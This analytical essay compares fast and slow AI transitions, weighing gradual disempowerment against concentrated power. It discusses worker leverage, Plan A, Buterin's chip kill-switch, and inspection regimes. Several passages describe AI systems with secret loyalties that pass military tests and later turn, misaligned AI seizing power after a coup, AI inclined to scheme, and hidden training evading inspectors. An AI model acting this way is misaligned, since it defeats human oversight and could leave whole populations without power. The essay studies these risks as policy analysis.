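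A law passed quickly can still be weak. National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* explains that the new law forbids employers to rely solely on AI when disciplining or firing someone. If they rely on it "primarily", a person has to confirm the decision using the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel files. But the law doesn't define "primarily", and the civil penalty is $500 per violation. If a proper review takes three hours of a manager's time at $60 an hour, skipping it saves $180. An employer who considered only this penalty would skip the review whenever the chance of being caught was below 36%. Public prosecutors can also seek punitive damages, which raises the employer's risk.

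According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, the vetoed bill would also have applied to hiring, promotion and most other employment decisions, protected independent contractors, and usually required employers to notify workers before using AI for these decisions. Another law that Newsom signed only requires employers to disclose more about mass layoffs caused by automation. A Californian employer could still replace a whole department with AI, as long as a person made that decision.

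### Why the order of steps matters

Several writers argue that people have to secure their rights before AI can replace them. Drago, like Kulveit and colleagues, argues in *The Intelligence Curse* that much of what employers and governments do for people results from their bargaining power. TIME's essay therefore urges people to strengthen democracy against corruption and economic pressure before AI lets governments and large companies do without them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* likewise argues that some agreements to share power are possible only in advance. One likely reason is that nobody knows yet who will come out ahead, so even powerful groups may accept an agreement as insurance.

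A simple model shows why the starting date can matter more than the number of years. Suppose people's leverage, the share of essential work they could withhold, falls steadily from 100% to zero over the transition. Assume also that they can win a lasting reform only if it takes effect while their leverage is at least 50%, and that the reform takes 6.6 years from proposal to application, as with the EU's duties for recruitment and credit.

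In a thirty-year transition, leverage falls to 50% in year 15. Reformers who start in year 8 succeed, but those who start in year 10 are too late. In a ten-year transition, leverage falls to 50% in year 5, so reformers have to start about a year and a half before the transition does. The longer transition gives reformers more time to start, but those who wait ten years end up less protected than those who start on time in the shorter one.

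The order in which AI replaces people also matters, even if their average leverage falls at the same rate. If a government automates its police and army in the first five years, most of the population may still have jobs for another twenty-five, but a general strike would face a force that can't refuse orders. If it automates accounting and freight first and leaves soldiers, police officers and judges until last, people keep their strongest protection, officials who can refuse orders, for most of the transition.

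Patel is optimistic about humanity's leverage over AI systems. He points out that humanity owns all the computing power and capital, and that the first AI systems able to do most intellectual work will still struggle with physical labour. This is a good reason to think people as a whole could bargain with AI systems. It is less reassuring for a bus driver who wants to bargain with her government, because she owns little of the computing power or capital. Her bargaining power comes from being able to withhold her labour, which AI may replace.

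People might gain leverage from information instead. AI companies train their models on what people write, draw and record, but one person's data is worth too little to bargain with. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) proposes that organisations negotiate over large pools of data on behalf of the people who produced them. Nurses, for example, could demand a guaranteed role in patient care before letting anyone train AI on recordings of their work. This leverage is temporary too. Nurses can't withdraw recordings that a company has already used, and they would lose their bargaining position if AI systems learned to improve without new human data.

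Even if people win rights in time, those rights may not outlast the leverage that won them. Patel notes that the American government still controls Apple, although nobody writing laws in 1780 imagined such a company. Laws can survive enormous economic change. But the government needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials throughout that change, so the example can't show what would happen if the government stopped needing them.

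If rights do depend on continuing leverage, people should use the leverage they have now to preserve it. A union that can stop a country's trains might choose between a generous pension for every driver and a permanent rule that a person must control each train. The pension is worth more to most drivers, but the government could cut it once trains could run without drivers. Under California's law, a union can make a similar exchange by signing a collective agreement that explicitly waives the human-review requirements, subject to conditions. Its members could sensibly accept higher wages in return, but the public would lose a safeguard without having a say in the decision.

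### Time bought and time used

A longer transition also gives opponents of reform more time. Companies that have installed AI systems don't want to pay for changes to them, and there are more such companies each year. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of how 33 parliaments have dealt with AI and work, argues that politicians can act before stable groups of winners and losers have formed. If so, waiting until those groups exist could make reform harder. Workers also have reason to organise before they lose their jobs, because they lose power earlier, for instance when their employer uses AI to monitor them or overrule their professional judgment.

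The European postponement supports this objection. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, complains that Brussels has only given itself more time. She wants lighter rules, but people who want stricter ones could also object that the delay settled nothing. The postponement became law eight months after the Commission proposed it in November 2025, while the original Act had taken more than three years. TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* cites media reports that large American and European technology companies had lobbied for weaker rules since the Act's adoption. The Commission denied that it was backing down and said that companies needed the standards and guidelines first.

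The EU postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems by sixteen months, which gave companies more time to install systems that may never have to meet them. Legal 500 explains that a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin will be exempt unless its design later changes significantly. A bank could introduce an AI system for credit decisions in November 2027 and use it for years without meeting the duties. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case, more than nine years after the Commission proposed the Act.

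California's experience is more mixed. Law360's *Calif. Legislators OK Requiring Oversight Of Workplace AI* reports that the state's Chamber of Commerce led a coalition against the first bill, which the governor then vetoed. The veto would have ended the effort if supporters had not had another year to write a bill he would sign, though they had to give up much of the first bill's scope. The extra time helped both sides, and we can't tell from one case which side it usually helps more.

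Defenders of a slowdown can reply that governments can attach conditions to extra time, as the Commission originally planned to do with its postponement. According to CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*, the high-risk duties would have applied six or twelve months, depending on the type of system, after the Commission confirmed that standards or guidelines were available. If that confirmation never came, the duties would have applied on fixed final dates. Those dates matter because companies help write technical standards and could otherwise have delayed their duties by working slowly. Legislators eventually chose to use only fixed dates.

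Either version let companies keep selling their systems while they waited. A stricter condition would stop new AI systems from taking high-risk decisions until the standards were ready. Companies would then lose money for every month of delay, which would give them a good reason to finish the standards. A slowdown could work the same way if people delegated each new area to AI only after they had passed the laws, set up the regulators and trained the staff that it required. The delays would also do harm. For example, patients might wait two years for a better diagnostic system because a committee couldn't agree on the wording of a standard.

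A legislature could also abandon these conditions, just as the EU changed its deadline six days before it arrived. A constitution or a treaty would make that harder, but both take longer to agree, and governments sometimes break them. The conditions would be safest while voters, workers and officials could still penalize a government for dropping them, so a government planning a thirty-year slowdown would need to put the hardest ones near the beginning.

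## Choosing a pace when both drift and concentrated power are dangers

A government that held AI back for thirty years would have to decide who may train powerful systems, who may use them and who is exempt. Whoever made those decisions would hold unusual power throughout that time. A slowdown can therefore concentrate power, with control passing to a small group of people instead of to AI systems.

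A fast transition can also concentrate power. If AI improves very quickly, a company six months ahead of its rivals may have systems that nobody else can match, and could use them to extend its lead or overpower a government. Slower progress makes a six-month lead less valuable. But if many firms and states keep competing, people have more years to hand over decisions to AI one at a time. If a single authority stops the competition, it keeps its privileges for as long as the slowdown lasts.

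### Fast or slow, central or dispersed

| Transition | Who holds power | What probably goes wrong first |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, central control | The leading AI company, or the government that directs it | The leader uses its advantage to take power for good |
| Fast, dispersed control | Many companies and states, with changing leads | An accident or attack that nobody had time to prepare for |
| Slow, central control | A national project or an international authority | The controllers make temporary powers permanent |
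| Slow, dispersed control | Many organisations under ordinary regulation | Competitors delegate until people can't take decisions back |

Each combination has defenders. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, says that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wants the United States to race to a decisive advantage and then essentially force China to limit its computing power. Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thinks this could combine the faults of a race with those of central control. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, once outlined a gentler version in which a coalition of democracies takes the lead and offers a share of AI's benefits to countries that support it. A leader could also give up some of its lead to proceed more cautiously. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself in the essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, calls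 this "burning a lead". It depends on the leader slowing down voluntarily, since nobody can force it to.

Some people want AI to arrive quickly and spread widely, hoping that no one could dominate if everyone had it. Buterin replies that this won't prevent domination if attacking is easier than defending. If one small laboratory could start a pandemic, frightened people might accept a protector, who might then never give up power.

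Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want an international ban on advanced AI, and the delay in *AI 2040* would also need strong enforcement. How much power the enforcers gain depends on whether they must obey the ban themselves. If nobody may build advanced AI, inspectors can punish people but have no better AI than anyone else. Carlsmith, however, thinks a pause should leave room for safety research and for approving systems that prove safe. Some people would then keep working with systems that everyone else was denied.

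Drago and his co-author Rudolf Laine come closest to defending a slow, dispersed transition. They want people and AI to do complementary work for as long as possible, so that many firms and individuals can build skills and capital before AI can do everything. But competitive selection could wear away human oversight during those years.

### Does drift end in rule by a few people?

Power may not stay dispersed during a slow transition to AI. Davidson thinks the most convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people in charge. Even if everyone else lost their influence, somebody would still own the data centres and command the army. He treats gradual disempowerment less as a separate danger than as a useful way to understand how misaligned AI or concentrated power could come about.

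He guesses that a loss of all human control despite solved alignment is about ten times less likely than rule by a few. If so, it would have to be about ten times as bad to matter equally in choosing a pace. Some people would say it is, because a ruling group still needs food and clean air, and its members may quarrel, die or decide to share power again. But AI could keep such a group in power much longer than any past dynasty, because the group would no longer need soldiers and officials who might turn against it.

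One of Kulveit's co-authors doubts that the owners would stay in control. Shareholders often have little idea what their companies are doing, and many chief executives don't understand most of what happens in theirs. Competition could also keep a chief executive from ending a harmful practice that all her rivals follow.

The commenter who had raised the objection was not persuaded, because shareholders can know little about a company and still receive its profits, which they can spend as they like. For everyone to lose, that money has to go somewhere else, and the commenter asked for a simple story showing how. The story would have to end with power held by AI systems whose values no human endorses, rather than by shareholders, dictators or corrupt politicians.

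In such a story, a few families could first become the only people with any influence, and their grandchildren could then let AI systems manage everything because they had never done it themselves. Davidson finds the second step hard to argue for, since a small group can see the danger and agree on a response. His objection is strongest over five or ten years, while the people who won control are still alive and paying attention. Over thirty years or more, their successors would also have to see the danger and agree on a response.

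### Taking power and no longer needing people

In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to seize control of the Soviet Union but failed within three days, partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament. *AI-enabled coups* (2025), a report from Forethought that Davidson co-wrote, explains how AI could remove this obstacle. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey her alone. The head of an AI company could build military systems with a secret loyalty, so that they pass the army's tests but later turn against it. Or a few insiders could keep the best systems for hacking, planning and weapons design to themselves until nobody could resist them.

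Slower progress makes it harder for insiders to keep such an advantage, because rivals have time to catch up. It also gives auditors more time to look for secret loyalties, though any loyalty they miss has more time to spread, such as when the company uses the affected system to train its successors. Slower progress does least to stop a ruler from replacing her soldiers with machines. If she buys obedient machines over twenty years instead of two, her army ends up just as obedient, and each purchase may cause less alarm.

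A comment on *AI-enabled coups* adds that anyone attempting such a coup would have to trust AI systems to seize power for her, and couldn't easily use people to control them meanwhile. Misaligned systems could then keep the power for themselves. If so, precautions against human coups also give some protection against AI takeover.

The second route to concentrated power is what Drago and Laine call the "intelligence curse", after the resource curse of oil-rich states. Companies and governments that get their income from AI have less reason to spend money on people, and power passes to whoever owns or taxes the AI, even if none of them planned to take it from others. Each budget would be a little less generous to people than the last, so, unlike in a coup, judges and soldiers would have no single act to resist. Davidson worries more about coups because he expects them to leave power in fewer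 hands.

One reader of Drago and Laine's essays objects that comparing Norway with Congo proves little, since the two countries differ in too many other ways. The reader also finds the essays' scenario implausible because it seems to assume that AI stops improving after it can do every job but before it becomes dangerous, and that a handful of owners then stay roughly level with one another.

If governments halted AI just after it became able to do most jobs and held it there for twenty years, they would keep their societies in the condition that the intelligence curse requires. An unrestrained race would do this only by a strange coincidence. A pause is safer for ordinary people if it begins while employers and governments still need their work.

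Limits on the people who run the pause also have to come early. Wiens (2013), in *Natural Resources and Institutional Development*, formally models states that come to rely on resource revenue. In this model, if institutions didn't already limit a country's leaders, those leaders have little incentive to create limits once the money arrives. An argument about incentives doesn't prove what leaders have done, but this one fits a pausing authority well. Legislators would have more influence over the authority's rules before it controlled the most valuable technology in the world than afterwards.

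### Adding up the risk of capture

Suppose that one authority controls advanced AI throughout a slow transition. Each year there is a chance *p* that a small group captures the authority and nobody can remove them. The chance that this happens at some point in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ:

| Yearly chance of capture | Over 5 years | Over 10 years | Over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1% | 2% | 6% |
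| 0.5% | 2% | 5% | 14% |
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 26% |

All the figures in this calculation are illustrative, because the kind of central authority it describes has never existed and nobody has measured its risk. Suppose a fast transition carries a single 15% risk that whoever leads takes power permanently. Thirty years of central control is then riskier if the yearly chance of capture is 1%, and less risky if it is 0.2%. The risks are equal at about 0.54% a year.

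People would struggle to tell whether their authority had a high or low risk of capture. An authority with a 1% yearly risk would have a 90% chance of avoiding capture for ten years, and one with a 0.2% yearly risk would have a 98% chance. A decade of good behaviour would therefore be weak evidence about whether another two decades would be safe.

The comparison also leaves out the end of the slow transition, when somebody may still gain a decisive lead. If slower progress cut that final risk from 15% to 5%, the total risk over thirty years would be about 30% with a yearly risk of 1%, and 11% with 0.2%. A longer wait also exposes people to other catastrophes, such as wars and pandemics, that safe advanced AI might have helped prevent.

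The yearly risk probably wouldn't stay constant either. Controllers would choose their own successors, learn which officials would go along with them and acquire better AI. If the risk rose steadily from 0.2% to 1.8% a year, the thirty-year total would again be about 26%, but the total for the first ten years would be only about 5%. This favours centralising control briefly, at the most dangerous time, and then distributing it more widely, provided the controllers can be made to give it up. Dispersing control from the start would avoid this risk, but careful firms, which grow more slowly, would fall further and further behind.

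### Sharing the power to stop AI

Buterin suggests giving several bodies joint control over the world's AI hardware. The large AI chips used in data centres would contain a secure component that lets them run only if three major international bodies all sign an authorisation each week. At least one of the three would have no military ties. Every signature would cover all chips at once, so the signers couldn't switch off one country's machines and leave another's running. In an emergency, they could cut worldwide computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. Consumer devices would be exempt. Buterin would support the scheme only if he became convinced that legal liability rules were too weak.

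This arrangement separates the power to stop AI from the power to use it. Someone who took control of one of the three bodies could halt the world's AI but couldn't reserve it for herself. She could still demand favours in return for her weekly signature. If two of the three signatures were enough, no single body would have that leverage, but two could keep AI running despite the third's warnings.

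A deep pause also makes hidden chips more valuable. Suppose a state secretly controls 2% of the world's computing power. If the authorities shut down 90% of the rest, the state has about 17% of what is still running. If they shut down 99%, it has about 67%. A pause meant to stop anyone from dominating could give a large advantage to a state that successfully hides its chips. Buterin accepts that the scheme is only a stopgap, because a laptop will probably be able to do in five years what takes a supercomputer today.

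### Checking on a rival

States would be more willing to share control if each could check that the others were following the rules. Carlsmith argues that they may have more reason to cooperate than talk of an arms race suggests. In his example, a country that builds superintelligence first faces a 50% risk of human extinction. If its rival builds it first, the risk is 60%. If both go slowly, it is 10%. A country that expects its rival to race should probably race too. But if the rival holds back, racing adds 40 percentage points to the risk, and winning may not be worth that.

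By Carlsmith's numbers, holding back carries an extinction risk of 10% + 50% × *x*, where *x* is the chance that the rival is secretly racing. Racing carries a risk of at least 50%. Judged by extinction risk alone, holding back is safer unless the country is more than 80% sure that its rival is cheating, so even imperfect inspections could provide enough reassurance. The threshold would be lower for a government that cared a great deal about who ruled afterwards, and a government that didn't believe in the danger might race whatever it learned.

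Inspectors can look for data centres, which are large and use a lot of power, and for chips, which come from very few manufacturers. Better algorithms are much easier to hide. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half. A pause might slow algorithmic progress by leaving researchers less computing power for experiments, though AI that does research could speed it up.

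Carlsmith concludes that a large coalition could probably prevent dangerous systems for at least a few years, but he sees hidden research as a serious and possibly fatal obstacle to a pause of several decades. To be highly confident that nobody was doing such research, governments would need surveillance that he finds much scarier than monitoring chips. A thirty-year pause would therefore need its most intrusive powers in the later decades, when those enforcing it would also have had the most time to entrench themselves.

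Approving new AI systems internationally is also difficult. Within one country, a regulator can certify an aircraft without building aircraft, and competing manufacturers can trust it with their designs. An international AI regulator would employ people from rival states, and each state would expect the others' nationals to pass its secrets home. States could avoid this by sharing all their research or by merging their projects, but a merged project would bring back central control.

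### Wide access to limited systems

Drago and Laine want to spread AI widely but favour systems that do only part of what a person does. One system might find information, another predict the results of a decision and a third carry it out, while a person chooses the goal and deals with exceptions. Buterin similarly wants developers to build tools for now and later connect people and machines more closely, for example through brain–computer interfaces. If this worked, no small group would have a monopoly on AI, and organisations would still need people to direct it.

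The limits may not last, because a programmer can connect several partial systems into one that acts by itself. A firm that did so could save the salary of the person who would otherwise work between them. Drago and Laine accept that complete AI agents may prove more competitive in the long run, so they see this approach mainly as a way to gain time.

Wide access also protects people from a coup only if the systems they can use are nearly as good as those the plotters have. A public tool that helps a journalist read contracts won't protect her from a private system that can break into her computer. *AI-enabled coups* therefore recommends that AI companies share their most advanced systems with several parties who can check one another. A court or legislature with access to the same AI as the president could at least find out what it can do. Giving everybody that access would increase the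 risk of attacks by criminals, so companies would probably have to limit it to a certain number of institutions.

### Powers that expire

Carlsmith mentions expiry dates as one way to stop an international AI authority from entrenching itself. They have a mixed record. In November 1974, days after bombs killed 21 people in Birmingham, the British parliament passed an anti-terrorism law with "Temporary Provisions" in its title. Parliament kept renewing or replacing it for a quarter of a century, then passed a permanent law in 2000. But most of the temporary powers in Britain's Coronavirus Act ended after two years, as planned.

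An expiry date puts the burden on those who want to keep a power, because the power lapses unless they win a vote. The danger from AI may still be real whenever the power comes up for renewal, so they could have a good argument every time. Legislators could make each extension harder to get than the last by requiring a larger majority each time, but this would also let a minority end a pause that was still necessary.

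But a vote is useless if the controllers can ignore it. British ministers relied on police officers and judges who would stop using the old powers once they lapsed, but an authority with its own AI police might not need such people. Buterin's chips could make expiry harder to ignore. If the authority's AI systems ran only on chips that needed weekly signatures from bodies it didn't control, the systems would stop working if those bodies stopped signing. The authority would then have to replace the chips to stay in power, which is much harder than ignoring a vote.

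### Defence without a central protector

Buterin's broader answer to the trade-off is to reduce the need for central protectors. He calls this d/acc, short for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. People would speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, and choose those that don't require anyone to obey a central authority.

He imagines a new virus in 2042. Many buildings already filter their air, and people carry testers that detect the virus from a breath. About 60% wear masks when the tester finds it nearby and stay at home if they are infected. The outbreak dies out within two months without any government ordering people indoors. The public has less reason to grant emergency powers when it can protect itself, so such defences could lower the risk of capture as well as the damage from an attack. Drago and Laine make a similar case for preventing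 catastrophes, because they expect a frightening one to allow plans for central control that are politically impossible today.

The criticism Buterin found most compelling was that societies might need fifty years to build all of these defences, while some AI safety researchers expect AI to match people within three years and become superintelligent three years after that. Someone would then have to slow the dangerous technologies too, so he discusses liability and the pause on computing power. One of his suggestions is to make companies liable if an AI system takes over their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe. This would give a hospital group or power company a strong reason to secure its computers before an attack. But he thinks armed forces are the most likely source of a disaster with superintelligent AI, and governments usually exempt them from such rules.

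Defence also needs money, which can be hard to raise. Clean air in a railway station benefits even people who paid nothing for it, and a company that gives away its vaccine designs can't easily make money from them. Buterin acknowledges that the leading vaccine and brain–computer interface projects are still proprietary. He has experimented with ways to fund open projects, but that funding would have to grow enormously to compete with what companies and armies spend on AI.

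Even excellent defences would do little to prevent gradual disempowerment. Buterin writes that AI might take over the world by hacking computers, creating a plague, or persuading people to trust it or distrust one another. A country could be safe from all three and still stop needing its citizens' work. The tools he emphasises, which keep people involved, address this problem more directly than defences such as air filters, but competition may favour systems that leave people out.

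Buterin also wants every serious project to plan how it will prevent power from concentrating, just as it plans how to make money, according to the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog. His example is Lido, a pool that holds 24% of the ether people have committed to running the Ethereum network. He considers it harmless because many independent operators run it and its members share in governing it. Lido also depends on its members' ether, which they can take elsewhere. Citizens would have much less to withdraw if their government no longer depended on their work or taxes.

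## How proposals for a slower transition answer the problem

People who propose a slower transition usually worry most about misaligned AI or a race to build it. A plan that dealt with both could still leave citizens with nothing to withdraw. Four questions help to judge how well each plan would protect them:

- Which of the four speeds would it change: capability, adoption, delegation or institutional adaptation?
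- Would employers and governments still need people while it lasted?
- How would anyone notice that people were losing influence?
- What would end the slowdown?

### A slowdown in which most jobs disappear

The most detailed plan is *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Thomas Larsen, one of its six authors, told Axios that development should take "many, many years, maybe a decade or so" instead of one year. Larsen and his co-authors think something like the plan has a 5 to 20% chance of happening, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who published an interview with one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, for 80,000 Hours. Even if it does happen, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15%, but he thinks every alternative is worse.

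In the scenario, the two governments take control of the AI chip supply, track down about 98.5% of existing chips and move them into data centres that the other side can inspect. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, describes the next stage in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). AI companies continue to train and sell new systems, but under a capability ceiling that the two countries raise together. In the mid-2030s the governments hold the ceiling at about the level of the best human experts, and researchers use systems at that level to work out how to align more powerful ones.

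Plan A slows the growth of AI capabilities but is meant to spread AI quickly. Kokotajlo thinks it would be dangerous for a few companies to have much better AI than everyone else. He wishes AI companies would automate "miscellaneous other jobs first" and their own last. That would make it harder for one company to race ahead, but accountants and caseworkers would lose their bargaining power before AI researchers did.

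The economy grows extremely fast during this slowdown. A footnote in the scenario, which a reader quotes under the AI Futures Project's announcement, has world output growing about 200-fold in the 2030s, or about 70% a year. At that rate output doubles every 16 months, so Rodriguez and Cox's description of it as roughly doubling every year is slightly too high as an average. One doubling a year is the limit that governments set by capping computing power and letting companies trade permits for it. Ten years of growth at that limit would raise output about 1,000-fold.

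Rodriguez and Cox also report that in the scenario only 8% of Americans still have jobs in 2036 and 2037. The scenario measures jobs against the population, including people who aren't looking for work, so this doesn't mean 92% unemployment. On that measure, 62% have a job in 2027, so about seven in eight jobs disappear within ten years. Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?* similarly reports that AI accounts for 85% of labour by 2035 in the scenario. Plan A would delay superintelligence by ten years, but most people would lose the ability to strike well before then.

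### What would protect people instead

Kokotajlo acknowledged this danger in an earlier interview with Rodriguez, saying that "whoever controls all the AIs does not need humans". Plan A is meant to prevent anyone from controlling them all. Companies would have to publish how they train their systems and what values they put into them, which would let rivals catch up. By the mid-2030s, many companies in many countries would sell similar AI. Kokotajlo compares the information about it to the list of ingredients on food.

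This is a good defence against a company that wants to manipulate an election with AI that nobody else has or understands. It does less to protect citizens whose government wants to replace its staff with AI. Competition among suppliers could even make people easier to replace, because a ministry that can choose among twenty interchangeable suppliers can dismiss its clerks cheaply without becoming dependent on any one company.

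People's incomes would come from a citizen's dividend. The American government would charge companies for permits to use computing power and robots, and distribute most of the money among all adults. Benzinga gives the dividend as $45,000 a person in 2032 and $1 million in 2035. Alexander's figures, which he adjusts for falling prices, are $25,000 in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035. Under either set of figures, Americans would be rich, but their government would depend on permit fees for its revenue, much as an oil state depends on oil.

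Most of humanity, living outside the United States and China, would have an even weaker claim. Adults there would at first receive an average of $1,200 a year from the American government, rising by 2035 to $10,000, a hundredth of what Benzinga reports for an American. They couldn't vote out the government that paid them. Their own governments would join the deal as observers with little say, and Alexander calls their inclusion "a nice gesture" that isn't strictly necessary.

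Americans would still have the vote, and Plan A aims to make it more effective. AI forecasters with good track records would predict each policy's likely effects for voters and politicians. If the forecasters were honest, a voter with a secure income and plenty of free time might understand politics much better than most people do today. However, society would be changing faster than she could follow. Kokotajlo expects AI systems to think about 100 times as fast as people, and society to change at a speed between the two. People would also have to rely on voting without the influence they once had through strikes, taxes and the government's need for soldiers.

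Voters could try to write their protections into law before they lost their jobs, but they would have little time. If the share of Americans with jobs stayed at 62% until the start of 2033, then fell steadily to 8% by the start of 2037, half the jobs would be gone by spring 2035. A reform that took as long as the EU's duties for high-risk AI would have to begin in autumn 2028 to take effect by then. In the interview, Rodriguez imagines a president deciding in 2028 or 2029 whether to seek a deal with China.

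It also matters who the remaining 8% are. American governments at all levels employ about 23 million civilians, roughly 8 or 9% of adults. If those still working were mostly police officers, judges, teachers and officials, a president would still need their cooperation, and soldiers could still refuse her orders. If they were entertainers, priests and the managers of AI companies, she could govern without nearly all of them. The economy might grow almost as fast in either case.

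### Inspecting chips and switching them off

Plan A's inspectors examine chips, training and research. They could catch a country building a secret AI system, but they wouldn't be looking for a ministry that had stopped listening to its citizens. Employment figures would show how quickly people were losing their jobs, but nobody would treat the losses as a warning, because Plan A predicts them and provides a dividend to make up for them.

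Even technical supervision could fall behind. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader imagines an American AI regulator with only 200 staff, because an agency can't easily more than double in size each year. Fifty of them joined because they were worried about an ocean data centre that harms fish. An Indian company publishes a new training method in too little detail, and academics complain that its AI seems smarter than the tests show. Before the regulators agree on a response, European and American companies have probably copied the method. A month later, a report suggests that AI systems have become more inclined to scheme. By then the president would have to confront several world leaders over a score that few people understand.

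The reader doubts that regulators could slow the discovery of better training methods by more than a factor of two this way, and has more confidence that governments could control factories and chips. The story is invented, but the scenario's appendix on how the deal might fail describes similar weaknesses, with regulators deferring too much to companies and officials approving safety arguments because they want them to be true.

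Kokotajlo also wants the plan to be reversible, so that if the deal broke down, the world would return to roughly where it was before. Computing power would keep growing during the slowdown, perhaps tenfold or a hundredfold. If the two countries then started racing, they could go much faster than if they had never paused. Each side would therefore need to be able to destroy the data centres the other had built since the deal.

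This would destroy 90% of computing power if it had grown tenfold, and 99% if it had grown a hundredfold. By 2037 those data centres would do most of the economy's work. The director of the benefits agency couldn't risk switching off even one AI system, and under this plan whole countries would depend on the machines for food, medicine and their dividends. The prospect of losing them might persuade leaders to keep the deal, but it would also make people more dependent on the deal, and destroying data centres wouldn't put anyone back in charge of a hospital or a tax office. The plan's speed helps a little, since someone who lost her job in 2034 would probably remember how to do it in 2037.

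### What happens in 2040

The slowdown ends when people are very certain that AI systems are aligned, which Alexander says could happen around 2040. Rodriguez and Cox report that the pause may continue indefinitely if nobody has solved alignment by then. A co-author adds in the discussion that if researchers couldn't safely contain expert-level AI, governments would have to pause at a lower level.

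But Alexander also gives several reasons why a long pause might fail. Arms control agreements break down. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for a few decades, and the last of them expired in 2026. China or the United States might train dangerous AI on the 1.5% of chips that inspectors never found, though the authors estimate this would take more than a decade. Better chips and methods would eventually let someone train such AI on ordinary university computers. During a pause, the world would also remain exposed to pandemics and nuclear war, which safe AI might prevent. The plan permits an indefinite pause, but its supporters doubt that the world could sustain one.

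Once people trust the AI systems, they give AI control of what Astral Codex Ten calls the "sovereignty layer" of government. Presidents and party leaders still make policy, but AI has the final say over things like nuclear weapons. If a president attempts a coup or tries to launch a missile for no reason, the AI refuses.

This would be a deliberate handover rather than a drift, which answers part of the worry about gradual disempowerment. But the line between policy and a coup is often unclear. Under Plan A, an AI system might have to decide whether to stop a president who postponed an election because of a flood, or who dismissed a general who had criticised her. Whether people still governed themselves would depend on whom the AI served. Alexander expects each country to give its AI its own values or leave this to companies and individuals. The systems would then settle their conflicts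 by bargaining in ways that people couldn't follow.

The AI Futures Project asked a former part-time consultant to publish his remaining criticisms alongside its scenario, and he wants a far slower handover. In the scenario, alignment becomes a science in 2038, people begin to trust AI in 2039, and they hand over to it in 2040. He doubts that most people could understand and consent to such a change so quickly, and thinks each country's citizens should decide how much influence AI has there. He had advised the group to remove every date after the deal, because the right pace would depend on research and elections that nobody can predict.

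The same critic finds it hard to tell which parts of the scenario the group wants and which it merely expects. If the group thinks nothing slower is politically possible, readers may take the 2040 handover as what cautious people want. The critic says almost nobody else has asked for progress or a handover that fast. The critic also expects American and Chinese leaders to slow AI because they fear unrest and losing power at home, and would build any treaty on domestic laws. Leaders could use a deal imposed from the top to increase their own power.

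One of the scenario's authors replied that he sympathized with the criticisms, except for the claim that the group had uncritically assumed a sudden leap in AI. He pointed to his forecasting record and argued that the use of AI in AI research is already an important real-world effect. Kokotajlo has moved towards the critic's view of domestic law. In the late July interview, he said the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He expects this to slow China too, because Chinese progress largely builds on American progress.

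### Stopping near today's level

Other proposals would stop AI development before AI could do most people's jobs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out a treaty that would limit how much computation anyone could use to train an AI system and ban research towards superintelligence. A coalition led by the United States and China would track chips to enforce the treaty. People could keep using the AI they have now.

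Under such a treaty, employers would still need people for whatever current AI can't do. But they could keep handing over the work it can do, as the first welfare office did with a system that never improved. Kokotajlo thinks that even if AI stopped at today's level, it would change society over the next 20 years as much as the internet did. The treaty is meant to last until AI development can proceed without catastrophic risks, such as extinction, geopolitical instability and misuse. Governments could judge all three risks to be under control without checking whether their citizens still had any influence.

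One reader of Plan A prefers a much longer version of this, which would pause general-purpose AI as soon as possible, allow a few narrow uses such as drug development, and let the abilities AI had in 2026 spread through the economy over 50 to 100 years. The reader doesn't think even $1 million a year would make up for the problems of a society where most people could never find work.

Over 50 years, people would have many chances to learn what current AI is good for and to pass laws about it. They would also have to keep teaching the skills it replaced. The long pause would protect nurses and electricians, whose work AI still couldn't do, much better than it would protect caseworkers.

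Another reader proposes destroying many existing chips, the factories that make them and the machines those factories use. This reader estimates that rebuilding the industry and training advanced AI again would take 10 to 20 years, so if the agreement broke down, there would be time to make a new one. A co-author of Plan A replied that this might be as good as their plan or better, but he worried that a secret project with 100,000 chips would have a much greater advantage if nobody else had many.

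The reader also suggests that most AI chips fail after about five years of use. If so, destroying the chip factories would slow AI's progress and eventually reduce its use as well. Hospitals and ministries would have to go back to making decisions themselves. With a few years' notice, the benefits agency could rehire its former caseworkers while they still remembered the work, but without that notice claimants might go unpaid when the machines stopped.

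In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues instead that people should not build systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once. Systems with one or two of these qualities would remain legal as tools, and governments would enforce limits on computing power. This proposal would keep people necessary, because a tool that can't act by itself needs someone to direct it. But companies would be tempted to connect such tools into a system that needs no one to direct it, as they would be with Drago and Laine's partial systems.

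### One year's progress in five or ten

A proposal published online in September 2026 would slow AI without stopping it. Improvements on the scale of those in 2025 would take five to ten years instead of one. The slowdown would start as soon as possible and continue until someone built superintelligence, so governments wouldn't have to decide when to begin or end a pause. Its author also worries that researchers may need to study more advanced systems to solve alignment.

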